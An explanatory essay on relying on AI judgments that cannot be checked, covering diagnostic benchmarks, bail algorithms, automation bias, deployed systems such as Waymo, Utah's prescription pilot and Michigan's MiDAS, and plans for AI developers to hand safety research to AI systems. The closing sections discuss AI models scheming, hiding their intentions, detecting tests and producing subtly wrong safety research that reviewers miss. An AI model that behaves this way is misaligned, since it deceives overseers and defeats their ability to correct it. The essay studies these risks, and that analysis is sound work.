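The lack of good feedback weakens the case for relying on people but does little to strengthen the case for AI. A formula for predicting violence needs records of who became violent. An AI likewise needs outcomes to learn from or experts' opinions to imitate, so if nobody knows the outcomes, it may have learned from the same people whose intuition is in doubt. Evidence that people are also bad at a task is a reason to lower the confidence threshold for using AI, but anyone making that argument still needs evidence that the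 AI meets the lower threshold.

Kahneman and Klein also warn that professionals can be skilled at one part of their job and poor at another. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Anyone comparing an AI with doctors or auditors therefore needs to know how well those professionals make the particular judgment the AI would take over.

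### Diagnosing patients on paper

In a recent comparison from medicine, Microsoft published a study of its system MAI-DxO in *Science* on October 22, 2026. The system, announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide together what to ask a patient, which tests to order and when they know enough to make a diagnosis. Earlier medical AI usually received all the information at once, which is much easier than finding out what to look for (The Express Tribune, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026).

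Microsoft used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a second set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard, physicians using textbooks and the internet | 83% | 36% |
| Very hard, physicians without references | 83% | 22% |
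| Typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

These are big differences. On the emergency cases, the system's accuracy would have to fall by 33 percentage points in a real hospital to match the physicians'. A cheaper version of the system also got 81% of the very hard cases right.

The researchers could mark the answers because every case came with an expected diagnosis. When a journal publishes a case report, somebody has normally worked out what was wrong with the patient. The scores are therefore little evidence of how the system would do with patients whose illness nobody ever identifies. In the terms used for the experiments with hidden answers, this is a test on questions that doctors can answer with enough time and effort. It is a good test of that kind because it shows that the system needs less of both.

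The physicians in the study were generalists working alone, so they are not always the right comparison. A hospital with a baffling patient would normally call in specialists, and an AI that beats a lone generalist by 47 points might beat a team of specialists by much less, or lose to it. The comparison is more relevant to a small clinic without specialists.

An AI that makes fewer errors than doctors could still do more harm if its errors are more serious. Suppose an AI misses the diagnosis in 200 of 1,000 emergency patients and doctors miss it in 530. If the AI's misses include 30 heart attacks and the doctors' include only 10, patients might be safer with the doctors. Microsoft's figures can't be used to compare harm, because the simulated patients received no treatment and so had no outcomes. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston,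 where patients would talk to MAI-DxO and researchers would compare its assessments with physicians'. The comparison would show how often MAI-DxO and the physicians disagree, but the researchers would have to follow the patients to learn which assessments were right.

Other impressive comparisons need similar care. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model o1 did better than physicians on a range of tasks, including real emergency department cases. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro praised the work but pointed out that o1 was giving second opinions, which is different from making decisions while a patient waits. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* covers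 a study of 21 models on 29 standard cases. All of them got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing the other illnesses a patient might have. Doctors use that list to decide what to rule out first, so a system that scores well on the final diagnosis can still be a poor guide to the earlier steps.

### The people whom judges kept in jail

Microsoft had a known answer for every case, but bail records have a problem called selective labels, because nobody sees what the defendants whom judges jailed before trial would have done if released.

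Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) found a way round much of this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained an algorithm on arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. Their solution relies on two facts. First, when the algorithm and a judge disagree, the outcome is missing only if the algorithm would release someone the judge jailed. If it would jail someone the judge released, the records show what that person did. Second, some judges are much stricter than others, but the courts assign cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants on average.

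Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 830, of whom 120 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 90 fail to appear. The comparison then goes like this:

1. Start with the 830 people whom the lenient judge released. The records show how all of them behaved.
2. Have the algorithm pick the 130 it considers riskiest and treat them as jailed, which leaves 700 released, the same number as the strict judge.
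3. Count the failures among those 700. If the algorithm's 130 include 50 of the 120 people who failed to appear, 70 failures remain, compared with the strict judge's 90.

In this example the algorithm does better than the strict judge, and showing this doesn't require guessing what a jailed person would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the real algorithm also did better than the stricter judges. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

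In a simulation covering all defendants, the algorithm could cut crime, which here mainly means failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. These figures are less secure than the comparison between judges because they depend on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, based on similar people whom judges did release. If a judge jailed someone for a good reason that the records leave out, such as a threat made in the courtroom, the estimate of that person's risk would be too low.

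The same approach might work for kidneys, because some transplant centres accept organs that others refuse. Results at the less selective centres are evidence of what would have happened to kidneys that the stricter ones turned down, though the comparison would be weaker because patients aren't assigned to centres at random. No such comparison is available for the release of a powerful AI model, because developers have made few such decisions and no group of lenient developers has released hundreds of similar models whose effects researchers could count. The bail study also doesn't settle how high a risk should be before a judge jails somebody who hasn't been convicted, and more data wouldn't settle it either.

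### Keeping a person in charge

A popular compromise is to let the AI advise and a person decide. This makes decisions more accurate only if the person accepts most of the good advice and rejects most of the bad, and experiments have found people failing at both.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% of the scans right. Wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced, who were right about 46% of the time, compared with about 20% for the least experienced.

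*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite mistake. In its experiment, 373 people judged whether short personal accounts, for example of an operation or a car accident, were true. People are generally bad at this. In earlier research on one set of interviews, members of the public were right about 55% of the time, experts 59%, and the best algorithm 77%. In the new experiment, each participant saw a fictitious AI's verdict before answering. The AI was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for the others.

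The researchers scored the people and the AIs by the chance that they would rate a randomly chosen true account as more truthful than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. The accurate AI scored 0.90, but the people it advised scored 0.76, so they would have done better to copy its answers. The inaccurate AI scored 0.54 and the people it advised scored 0.57, a difference that could be due to chance.

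People were especially reluctant to accept that someone was lying. On a 100-point scale, they moved the AI's accusations an average of about 19 points towards "truthful", but its favourable verdicts only about 5 points the other way. They departed furthest from its most confident accusations. This is probably partly arithmetic, since a person who ignores the AI and rates most accounts as fairly truthful will end up furthest from the most extreme accusations. The researchers assigned the AI's confidence at random, so its confident verdicts were no more likely to be right than its less confident ones. A real system's confidence may indicate how likely it is to be right, so ignoring it could lead people to make more errors.

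*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to make the results worse when the AI was better.

This pattern isn't surprising. On a yes-or-no question where both mistakes are equally bad, overruling the AI helps only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrules it. When no one can check the AI's judgments, people will rarely find out whether overruling it helped, so they can't learn when to do it.

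The two mistakes are often not equally bad, though, and this is the best argument for giving a person a veto. Suppose a false accusation does nine times as much harm as believing a liar. Rejecting an accusation is then worthwhile whenever there is more than a 10% chance that it is false. People who reject many true accusations will look inaccurate in an experiment, although they may be preventing the worse harm. Loconte and colleagues suggest that the social consequences of calling someone a liar help to explain their results. A person who can stop an irreversible action but not start one may reduce the harm an AI does while lowering its accuracy. But a veto doesn't protect anyone when doing nothing also causes irreversible harm, as when a kidney is deteriorating.

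Apart from accuracy, another reason to put a person in charge can be to have somebody who must answer for the decision. A person who has no basis for disagreeing with the AI serves that purpose poorly. For example, a doctor who approves 300 recommendations a day without being able to judge any of them can't prevent mistakes, even though the doctor can be blamed for them.

### Whether machines should meet a stricter standard

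Rejecting an AI that makes slightly fewer mistakes than the people it would replace may seem inconsistent. Philosophers have debated this mainly in terms of transparency, meaning how well people can understand the reasoning behind a decision. *AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) describes the two sides. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that many proposed rules demand more transparency from machines than people normally provide, and more than is necessary. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) accept that this may be a double standard but think it is appropriate.

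Ross thinks both sides compare AI with the wrong people. We expect ordinary people to explain important decisions in terms most others can understand, but we don't expect this of specialists. A patient would need something like a medical education to follow a doctor's reasoning completely, and people reasonably leave home because a meteorologist says a hurricane is coming. Ross argues that transparency is valuable mainly because it helps people decide whom to trust, so using an opaque AI may be acceptable if people can establish its trustworthiness in other ways.

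The comparison with experts is fair for many systems, but it overlooks the scrutiny that experts get from their peers. Other specialists can usually follow reasoning that is opaque to patients, and can expose a colleague who is talking nonsense. Ross acknowledges that there may be nobody who understands how a very complex model reached its answer. For a judgment that no one can check, the lack of such scrutiny removes one of the few ways to catch a mistake.

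The public seems to want a stricter standard, at least for some uses. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, estimated from a survey that people would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. If people applied that standard strictly, they would refuse a car twice as safe as human drivers, and road deaths would stay twice as high as they would be with that car.

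Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to choose between three equally accurate kinds of AI. The first couldn't explain its decisions, the second explained them truthfully but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and the third explained them truthfully and reasoned like a thoughtful, informed person. A clear majority chose human-like reasoning in 5 of 16 areas, including bail, military targeting, allocating medical resources and advice on moral dilemmas. People cared least about human-like reasoning for predicting the weather and scheduling meetings. When asked about allocating kidneys and about self-driving cars, most called accuracy essential, and more than a quarter also thought it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information.

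The wording of the survey may have encouraged these answers, since few people would choose a "foreign" way of thinking over that of a thoughtful, informed person. The survey also told people that the systems were equally accurate, but nobody knows whether that is true of an AI whose judgments can't be checked. It can then be sensible to prefer reasoning one can follow, because it offers some chance of spotting an error. This only helps if the explanation describes how the AI actually reached its judgment. Keswani and colleagues point out that language models' explanations often don't, so people could trust a model because it sounds human, even though it reaches its answers in some other way.

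Holding AI to a stricter standard than people could mean requiring it to make fewer mistakes than they do, or requiring more evidence about how many mistakes it makes. The second requirement is easier to defend. Four differences between AI and people are relevant to the choice between these requirements.

The most important difference between an AI and the people it would replace is that the AI's mistakes are copied. If one judge has a foolish rule about whom to jail, it affects the defendants who come before that judge. If a city's courts all use one algorithm, the same rule affects every defendant in the city, and asking another court for a second opinion won't help. Where many mistakes at once do more harm than the same number spread out, there is good reason to demand a lower error rate from the AI. Otherwise, copying is less of an objection, and consistency is a benefit, since two similar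 defendants may now be treated differently because one of them happened to get a strict judge.

A second difference is that people have designed safeguards around human failures. Hospitals limit doctors' hours because tired people make mistakes, and ask surgical teams to count instruments because people forget things. An AI doesn't get tired, but it may make an absurd mistake that no safeguard was designed to catch. This is a good reason to test an AI in a real hospital and see how it fails before relying on it. It is also a reason to use AI alongside people, since a second reader is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first.

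The third difference is accountability. A careless surgeon can be sued or lose the right to practise, and fear of this may make surgeons more careful. An AI has nothing comparable to lose, but lawmakers can make the hospital or the developer liable, which would give them an incentive to be careful. Accountability also depends on somebody discovering the mistake. People who make judgments that no one can check are therefore already hard to hold accountable, so replacing them with AI may sacrifice less accountability than it seems.

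Finally, people know less about how an AI works and where it fails than they know about the experts it would replace. Suppose a hospital estimates from decades of experience that its doctors make a certain error 5% of the time, and from a few hundred test cases that an AI makes it 4% of the time. The AI's true rate could still be 7%, so the hospital can reasonably ask for more evidence before it switches, even though it holds both to the same error rate. This reason becomes weaker as evidence accumulates. After comparing the AI with its doctors on 50,000 patients whose diagnoses it later confirmed, the hospital might know more about the AI than about a doctor it hired last month.

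## Records of automated decisions already in use

People can also learn how reliable a system is by using it on real cases and watching what happens, but a mistake becomes evidence only if somebody notices it. A car crash is obvious immediately, while a wrongly renewed prescription may take months to cause harm. Michigan took almost four years to finish reviewing the fraud accusations its computer system had generated against unemployed people. When a donated kidney goes unused, people may never learn whether a different decision would have prevented that.

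### Driverless cars

Nobody checks a driverless car's decision to turn left before it turns, but people nearby can see whether it crashes. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, runs taxis without drivers in several American cities. Its peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) compares the cars' crashes over 56.7 million miles with human crash rates estimated from police reports and state mileage figures. The cars had 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

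By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles. EVwire reports Waymo's estimate that they had 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads, a reduction of 82%. The estimated reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 94%, or 45 crashes. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 155 injury crashes, compared with about 862 for human drivers, and about 3 serious crashes, compared with about 48.

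The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, reached a similar result in July 2026, finding 81% fewer injury crashes (Streetsblog USA, *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, 2026). For crashes of all kinds, it found 76% fewer in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the gap. Waymo's own figures for San Francisco fit this explanation, with 0.02 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.39 for human drivers. Serious crashes rarely go unreported, so that comparison is probably more reliable, though it rests on very few crashes.

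There isn't yet enough data to tell whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. If human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, they would have caused about two over the 220 million miles Waymo had covered, and an equally dangerous fleet would have an 11% chance of causing none. Waymo's figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and the large fall in that combined figure makes fewer deaths likely. But a system could avoid most ordinary crashes and still have a rare fault that kills people. If nobody died, 300 million miles would be enough to support a claim about deaths. Waymo needs about a year and a half to drive that far at 4 million miles a week, and its engineers will probably change the software in the meantime.

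Injuries are much more common than deaths, which is one reason Waymo could expand gradually. Its figures imply that human drivers have about 4 injury crashes per million miles. Over 5 million miles, cars as dangerous as human drivers would have about 20, and cars with Waymo's actual rate would have 3 or 4. The company could therefore learn a lot from its first few million miles, before exposing most of the public to the cars. It grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. Each crash harmed only a few people, the police and other drivers could see it, and Waymo could have taken the cars off the road. The early rides therefore served as a pilot that was very likely to catch the faults that mattered, except those that are both rare and deadly.

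### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. A doctor must already have prescribed the drug, and the system can't change the dose. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages:

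1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review between 5% and 10% of renewals each month.

The state later made the first stage stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the office must approve the move to the second stage. This is a clear improvement, since 250 renewals of allergy pills would be poor evidence about how the AI handles blood thinners. But 250 is still a small sample. If the AI made a dangerous mistake in 1 out of 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78% chance of finding none in 250.

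Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first stage, in which a doctor reviews every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI referred the other 28% to a doctor, and reviewers thought 31% of these referrals were too cautious. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical board, adds that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

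These results are encouraging but weaker evidence than they look. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has since started an independent review. They also judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, it and the reviewer might both approve the renewal without knowing about that symptom. The American College of Physicians also objects that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently.

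Doctronic also reports a higher figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first doctor or a second one approved it. A second opinion used this way can only raise the score. If first doctors objected to 9% of renewals at random, and second doctors reviewed only those and objected at the same random rate, at least one doctor would approve more than 99% of all renewals. The second doctors actually upheld about a third of the objections, which suggests that some were sound.

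Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more renewals, since reviewers found it too cautious. That might help patients, but the earlier reviews would then be evidence about a system that behaved differently, and the doctors would need to check the additional approvals with particular care.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter calling for the pilot to be suspended. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state had told it about the agreement only afterwards. The state refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was reviewing every decision (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). This is a good answer for the first stage, but the board was worried about later stages, when patients would receive drugs before any doctor had looked at the decision.

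The state's case for those later stages depends partly on what patients would get without the AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that doctors often approve renewals from a queue without much individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills based only on the record of what a patient has previously received. Delay also does harm, since researchers have linked about 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. But the memo concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that up-to-date medical records matter most for long-term illnesses, the kind the pilot covers. It also says nobody can yet describe the safety of AI renewals with confidence, partly because patients who choose the system may differ from others.

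Some mistakes would show quickly, for example if a patient on a blood thinner started bleeding. Others could go unnoticed for months, because neither a conversation nor a pharmacy record reliably shows that someone's kidneys are getting worse. The state received no reports of serious harm in the first three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but that is little evidence about harms that develop slowly.

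The memo proposes a sensible safeguard for some of the riskier drugs. Patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at about 90 days. The state has also removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. A later blood test limits how long a mistake can continue, although it can't show in advance whether a renewal is right. The office follows the same reasoning when it chooses what to test, and it requires more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

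### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan began using a system called MiDAS on new claims for unemployment benefits in October 2013. MiDAS flagged possible fraud and, in many cases, decided that a claimant was guilty without any person looking at the case. The state stopped these computer-only decisions in August 2015. It finished reviewing the findings two years later, and Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

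| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The Small Business Association of Michigan reports that the state overturned 43,928 findings in all. An earlier figure of 93% came from a first review of 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged as fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Involving a person did not make the findings reliable. The lower rate for cases that reached an investigator may mean that investigators caught some errors, but the agency may also have sent them different kinds of cases.

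A large share of the errors came from one mistaken rule, which the computer applied across the state. In a batch of reviews the agency reported in May 2017, 72% of the reversals involved wages it had averaged over a three-month quarter. Suppose someone earned $5,200 in the first 5 weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other 8 weeks. Averaging spreads the $5,200 over all 13 weeks, so the person seems to have earned $400 a week while claiming to be out of work.

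The state reversed some fraud findings without proof of innocence. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), reviewers reversed the averaging cases unless an employer supplied weekly wages, which employers were often reluctant to do. In most of the reversals across the whole review, MiDAS had correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly labeled it as intentional fraud, and wage records can't establish intent. The review covered only people the agency had accused, so it can't show how much fraud MiDAS missed.

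The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan's penalties were four times the amount in dispute, and the state collected them from people's wages and tax refunds, according to Government Technology. A refund in 2017 could not undo the consequences of going without that money in 2014, when people might have needed it for rent. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that a lawyer who sued the state worried that some people accused in earlier years might have no legal remedy.

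There were warning signs, but they could easily have been mistaken for success. The agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, which might also have happened if a new system had become very good at catching fraud. The lack of an appeal was also poor evidence that a finding was correct. People appealed only 4,955 of the findings that the agency later counted, or about 7%, and the review reversed about 70% of the rest.

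### Kidneys that might have found a recipient

The kidney system that Pollack and colleagues described in October 2026 has no record of real decisions, because they tested it only on past cases. It recommends keeping a kidney in the queue if there is at least a two-thirds chance that a patient will accept it within the first 100 offers. Nobody knows that chance exactly, so the system makes a recommendation only when the uncertainty can't change which action is better:

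1. Two simple models compare the kidney with groups of similar past kidneys, and each estimates a range for the chance of early acceptance.
2. If a model's whole range is above two thirds, it recommends keeping the kidney in the queue. If the whole range is below two thirds, it recommends taking the kidney out. A range of 49% to 71% includes two thirds, so the model makes no recommendation.
3. The system follows the models if they agree, or if only one makes a recommendation. Otherwise it defers the case for individual review.

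Researchers tested the system on 21,574 past kidneys that were not in its training data. It made 93.5% of the decisions and deferred the other 6.5%. The deferred cases went to a more complex model instead of to staff, so the results don't show how well staff would handle them.

When both models made the same recommendation, it matched what had happened to the kidney about 85% of the time. When only one made a recommendation, the figure was about 58%. The rule should produce some of these errors. Suppose a kidney is known to have a 60% chance of early acceptance. With the penalties that the researchers chose, keeping it in the queue has an expected penalty of 0.4, and taking it out has one of 0.3. Taking it out is better, even though 60% of such kidneys would have found a recipient early in the queue. It is therefore possible to be sure which action is better without being sure that it will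 turn out well. But when only one simple model made a recommendation, the more complex model was right about 66% of the time, with a lower average penalty, so the simple models could have avoided some of their errors.

A match with past records doesn't prove that a recommendation was right, since surgeons and patients may have refused some kidneys for bad reasons. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare the system's 113 rules with medical research and guidance. It recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and reversing 8. Six of the 8 reversals concerned donors with sudden kidney damage. Surgeons have often refused such kidneys, but recent studies suggest that many work well after a transplant. The researchers had specifically asked the agent to look for this problem, and doctors still need to review its advice. But if the advice is right, a system that perfectly predicted past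 refusals would repeat the mistake of refusing these kidneys.

The records are even less informative about what would have happened under the other choice. Of 2,738 discarded kidneys that weren't in the lowest-quality group, the system would have recommended taking 1,920 out of the queue. But the researchers left out donors whose kidneys had gone out of sequence, to study how the normal queue works, so their data can show that a kidney was likely to be hard to place through the queue, but not that anyone would have transplanted it if staff had taken it out.

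### When deploying and watching works

| System | When a mistake usually comes to light | What the available data can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars | At once | Whether they cause fewer deaths |
| Utah's prescription renewals | Before the drug is issued if the reviewer notices, otherwise days to months later | How safe renewals are without prior review |
| Michigan's fraud findings | On appeal, or in a review years later | How much fraud the system missed |
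| The kidney system | Often never | What would have happened to the same kidney under the other choice |

Watching a system in use works well when its mistakes are obvious, each does limited harm, and people can stop using it. When mistakes are hard to notice, waiting for complaints is a bad way to find them, but checking can still sometimes reveal them. If 85% of Michigan's computer-only findings were wrong, a careful review of ten chosen at random would almost certainly have exposed the problem in the first month. The computer made about 1,800 such findings a month, so each further month added about 1,500 that the state would later reverse.

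If the reviewers had accepted the computer's averaging of wages, they would have missed most of the errors. Suppose they missed 72%, the share that involved averaging in the agency's May 2017 figures. They would then have judged about 24% of the findings to be wrong, and would still have had a 94% chance of finding at least one error among ten cases. Michigan's error rate was so high that even a poor audit would probably have revealed the problem. A system that makes one serious mistake in 1,000 decisions is much harder to catch, particularly if the reviewers make the same mistakes.

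An audit should also include cases in which the system took no action. Utah's doctors review the renewals the AI declines as well as those it recommends, which is how they found that it was too cautious. To find out how much fraud the computer was missing, Michigan would have had to investigate some unflagged claimants.

For kidneys, staff would need to try both following the queue and bypassing it, not just audit past decisions. When the system defers because it can't tell which is better, staff could choose at random and compare the results. About 28,000 kidneys a year enter the allocation process, so if the system deferred 6.5% of them, the trial would have roughly 1,800 cases a year. It could show which choice leads to more transplants, but not how many extra transplants would justify bypassing the queue.

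## How AI developers plan and decide to rely on models they cannot check

Kidney staff could run a trial because they see many similar cases and a mistake in any one of them harms few people. AI developers have neither advantage in the decision they are planning. They intend to give AI systems most of the work of making later systems safe, and eventually the strategic choices too, when people can no longer judge that work themselves. If developers trust the wrong system, it may train its successor before anyone discovers the mistake.

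### Plans for handing over

Bowkis and colleagues based the plan they criticise partly on earlier ones, including one that the safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in February 2025. Clymer thinks people only need to build AI researchers good enough to replace them, and don't need to work out how to make a vastly superhuman AI safe. The AI researchers can then work on the next generation. He counts the handover to AI as complete once AI agents do most of the research and human oversight makes little difference to safety, even if someone still has to approve every release.

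Clymer compares the agents with the fallback, not with perfection. Handing over makes things safer if the agents are more capable than the researchers they replace in every way that matters to the job, and also more trustworthy. Developers can test capability fairly directly, for instance by removing a year of safety research from a model's training data and asking it to rediscover the results. Trustworthiness is harder to establish, because the agents must go on behaving as they did in the tests during work that would take people years. Clymer suggests four reasons a developer might have for expecting this:

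- The agents aren't pretending to be safe, and they will check each other for signs of change.
- They watch each other so closely that none could do harm without getting many others to join in.
- Supervised agents have already studied the handover so thoroughly that more human research would hardly change the answer.
- The agents gain from behaving well, for example through rewards that the developer pays later.

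A developer could combine these as argument legs, but a model that hides its intentions well could undermine several of them at once.

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, from April 2025, distinguishes two ways of deciding whether to believe an AI's research. People can judge the output by reading the argument and repeating the experiments, or they can judge the process that produced it by asking how the developer trained the AI, what it is trying to do and how well it has done elsewhere. Scientists often combine the two. A physicist may check some of a colleague's equations and accept the rest because the colleague is usually careful. Judging the output may be enough when an experiment has a clear result, but when experts can't agree on what a good argument would look like, people have to rely almost entirely on indirect evidence about the process. Carlsmith hopes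 that AI can speed up the experimental work first, and that this will help people learn when to trust it with the rest.

### A model as good as a group of good researchers

Ryan Greenblatt set out a more detailed plan in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026). He defines full deference as AIs doing virtually all the work of building safer successors, dealing with outside dangers such as a rival's unsafe AI, and deciding on strategy. People would be unable to keep control if the AIs turned out to be hostile. Developers could reach full deference in stages, deferring on some tasks while people keep doing others.

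Greenblatt wants developers to defer to a model that is only slightly more capable than the job requires. He expects more capable models to be more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. He also doubts that developers need the extra ability, since AIs about as clever as the best human experts might already work more than 30 times as fast. If developers need a smarter AI later, the AIs they already trust can spend a long time studying whether to build it.

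Greenblatt's target for the AIs' values and judgment is roughly what a diverse group of virtuous human safety researchers would achieve. He wants the AIs to be honest, accept correction and shutdown, make no attempt to seize power, and leave people in charge of long-term questions such as how to govern the world. Some critics say that safety researchers disagree so much that copying their judgment can't be enough. Greenblatt replies that poor judgment within the range of thoughtful researchers would mostly waste time, perhaps making progress five times slower, and that experiments would settle many of the disputes. This is plausible for disputes about how to train a model, but less convincing for disputes about whether a model is safe to release, where a mistake could do much more harm than wasting time.

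The AIs could start out imperfect, because their first job would be to improve themselves. A good enough AI would make its successor a little wiser and better aligned, which would do the same for the next. Greenblatt is fairly confident that some process like this is possible, but not sure how easy it would be to start.

Given a good start, he guesses, with a question mark after the figure, that the AIs have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as a month, over outside dangers. This assumes that developers have separately dealt with scheming, tampering and anything else that would make tests of behaviour highly misleading. Yet he thinks that for a careful developer with months to spare, scheming would account for most of the remaining risk. Such a developer might be 80% sure that a model isn't scheming and, if it isn't, 70% sure that it is good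 enough in other ways. If every other case ends badly, the chance of success is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50%.

Greenblatt would rely mainly on behavioural tests to find out whether a model is good enough. Developers could remove the later results of a field such as string theory from a model's training data and see how well it advances the field from that earlier stage. They could ask it to reproduce unpublished safety research from organisations such as MIRI, or test whether it cheats when cheating is easy. They could also train models under deliberately poor supervision, measure how much worse the models behave on tasks the supervisors couldn't check, and extrapolate, much as in the experiments with hidden answers.

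He expects these tests to help developers improve their models, but not to provide high assurance. The AIs will have to do work that people cannot grade, on a scale too large to test in full. Some of it, such as training a more capable AI, would be too dangerous to try as a test. A developer could run a trial a fifth as long as the real job, but people might then need years to check the AIs' work. If developers have only a few months, he thinks the testing will probably be a huge mess. He is also very uncertain how to turn the results into a probability that deference will go well, and without that probability nobody can tell whether a model has reached the confidence threshold.

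### How honest AI researchers could mislead people

Bowkis and colleagues also set scheming aside, at least for the first AI researchers, and still reach a much gloomier conclusion. They argue that AI researchers with no hidden aims could produce a convincing overall safety assessment that is catastrophically wrong. The argument goes like this:

1. Developers want an assessment that shows a low risk and is also calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things turn out that way.
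2. To produce one, somebody has to decide what indirect measurements imply about a model's behaviour in the world, and how to combine many results whose errors may be related. Both are hard-to-supervise tasks.
3. People make systematic mistakes at these tasks, so an AI that learns from their approval will learn some of the mistakes, and human reviewers will tend to miss them.
4. Even if every individual study is sound, the total can be badly wrong when the studies depend on a shared assumption.
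5. The developer may release the model before later research exposes the error.

Human researchers face all these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI to make the problems worse.

Training is one reason that errors in AI-produced research can be hard to catch. Developers reward AI systems for research that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will mostly be the kind people don't notice. Suppose a body of research contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they catch 50 and miss 50. Training then removes 45 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. Reviewers now catch only about 10 errors and may conclude that the research has become five times as reliable, but they still miss about 45.

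AIs that do research may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. An AI might put a secret test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing its purpose to the model being tested. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from clues too subtle for people to see, so they might detect a test in ways that no human reviewer would think to check.

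Another reason is that AI agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and the connections between thousands of studies are hard to trace. A further reason is that copies of one model tend to make the same errors because they have the same training. Finally, the argument that a very advanced AI is safe may use ideas that people can't follow, which would prevent them from finding its mistakes.

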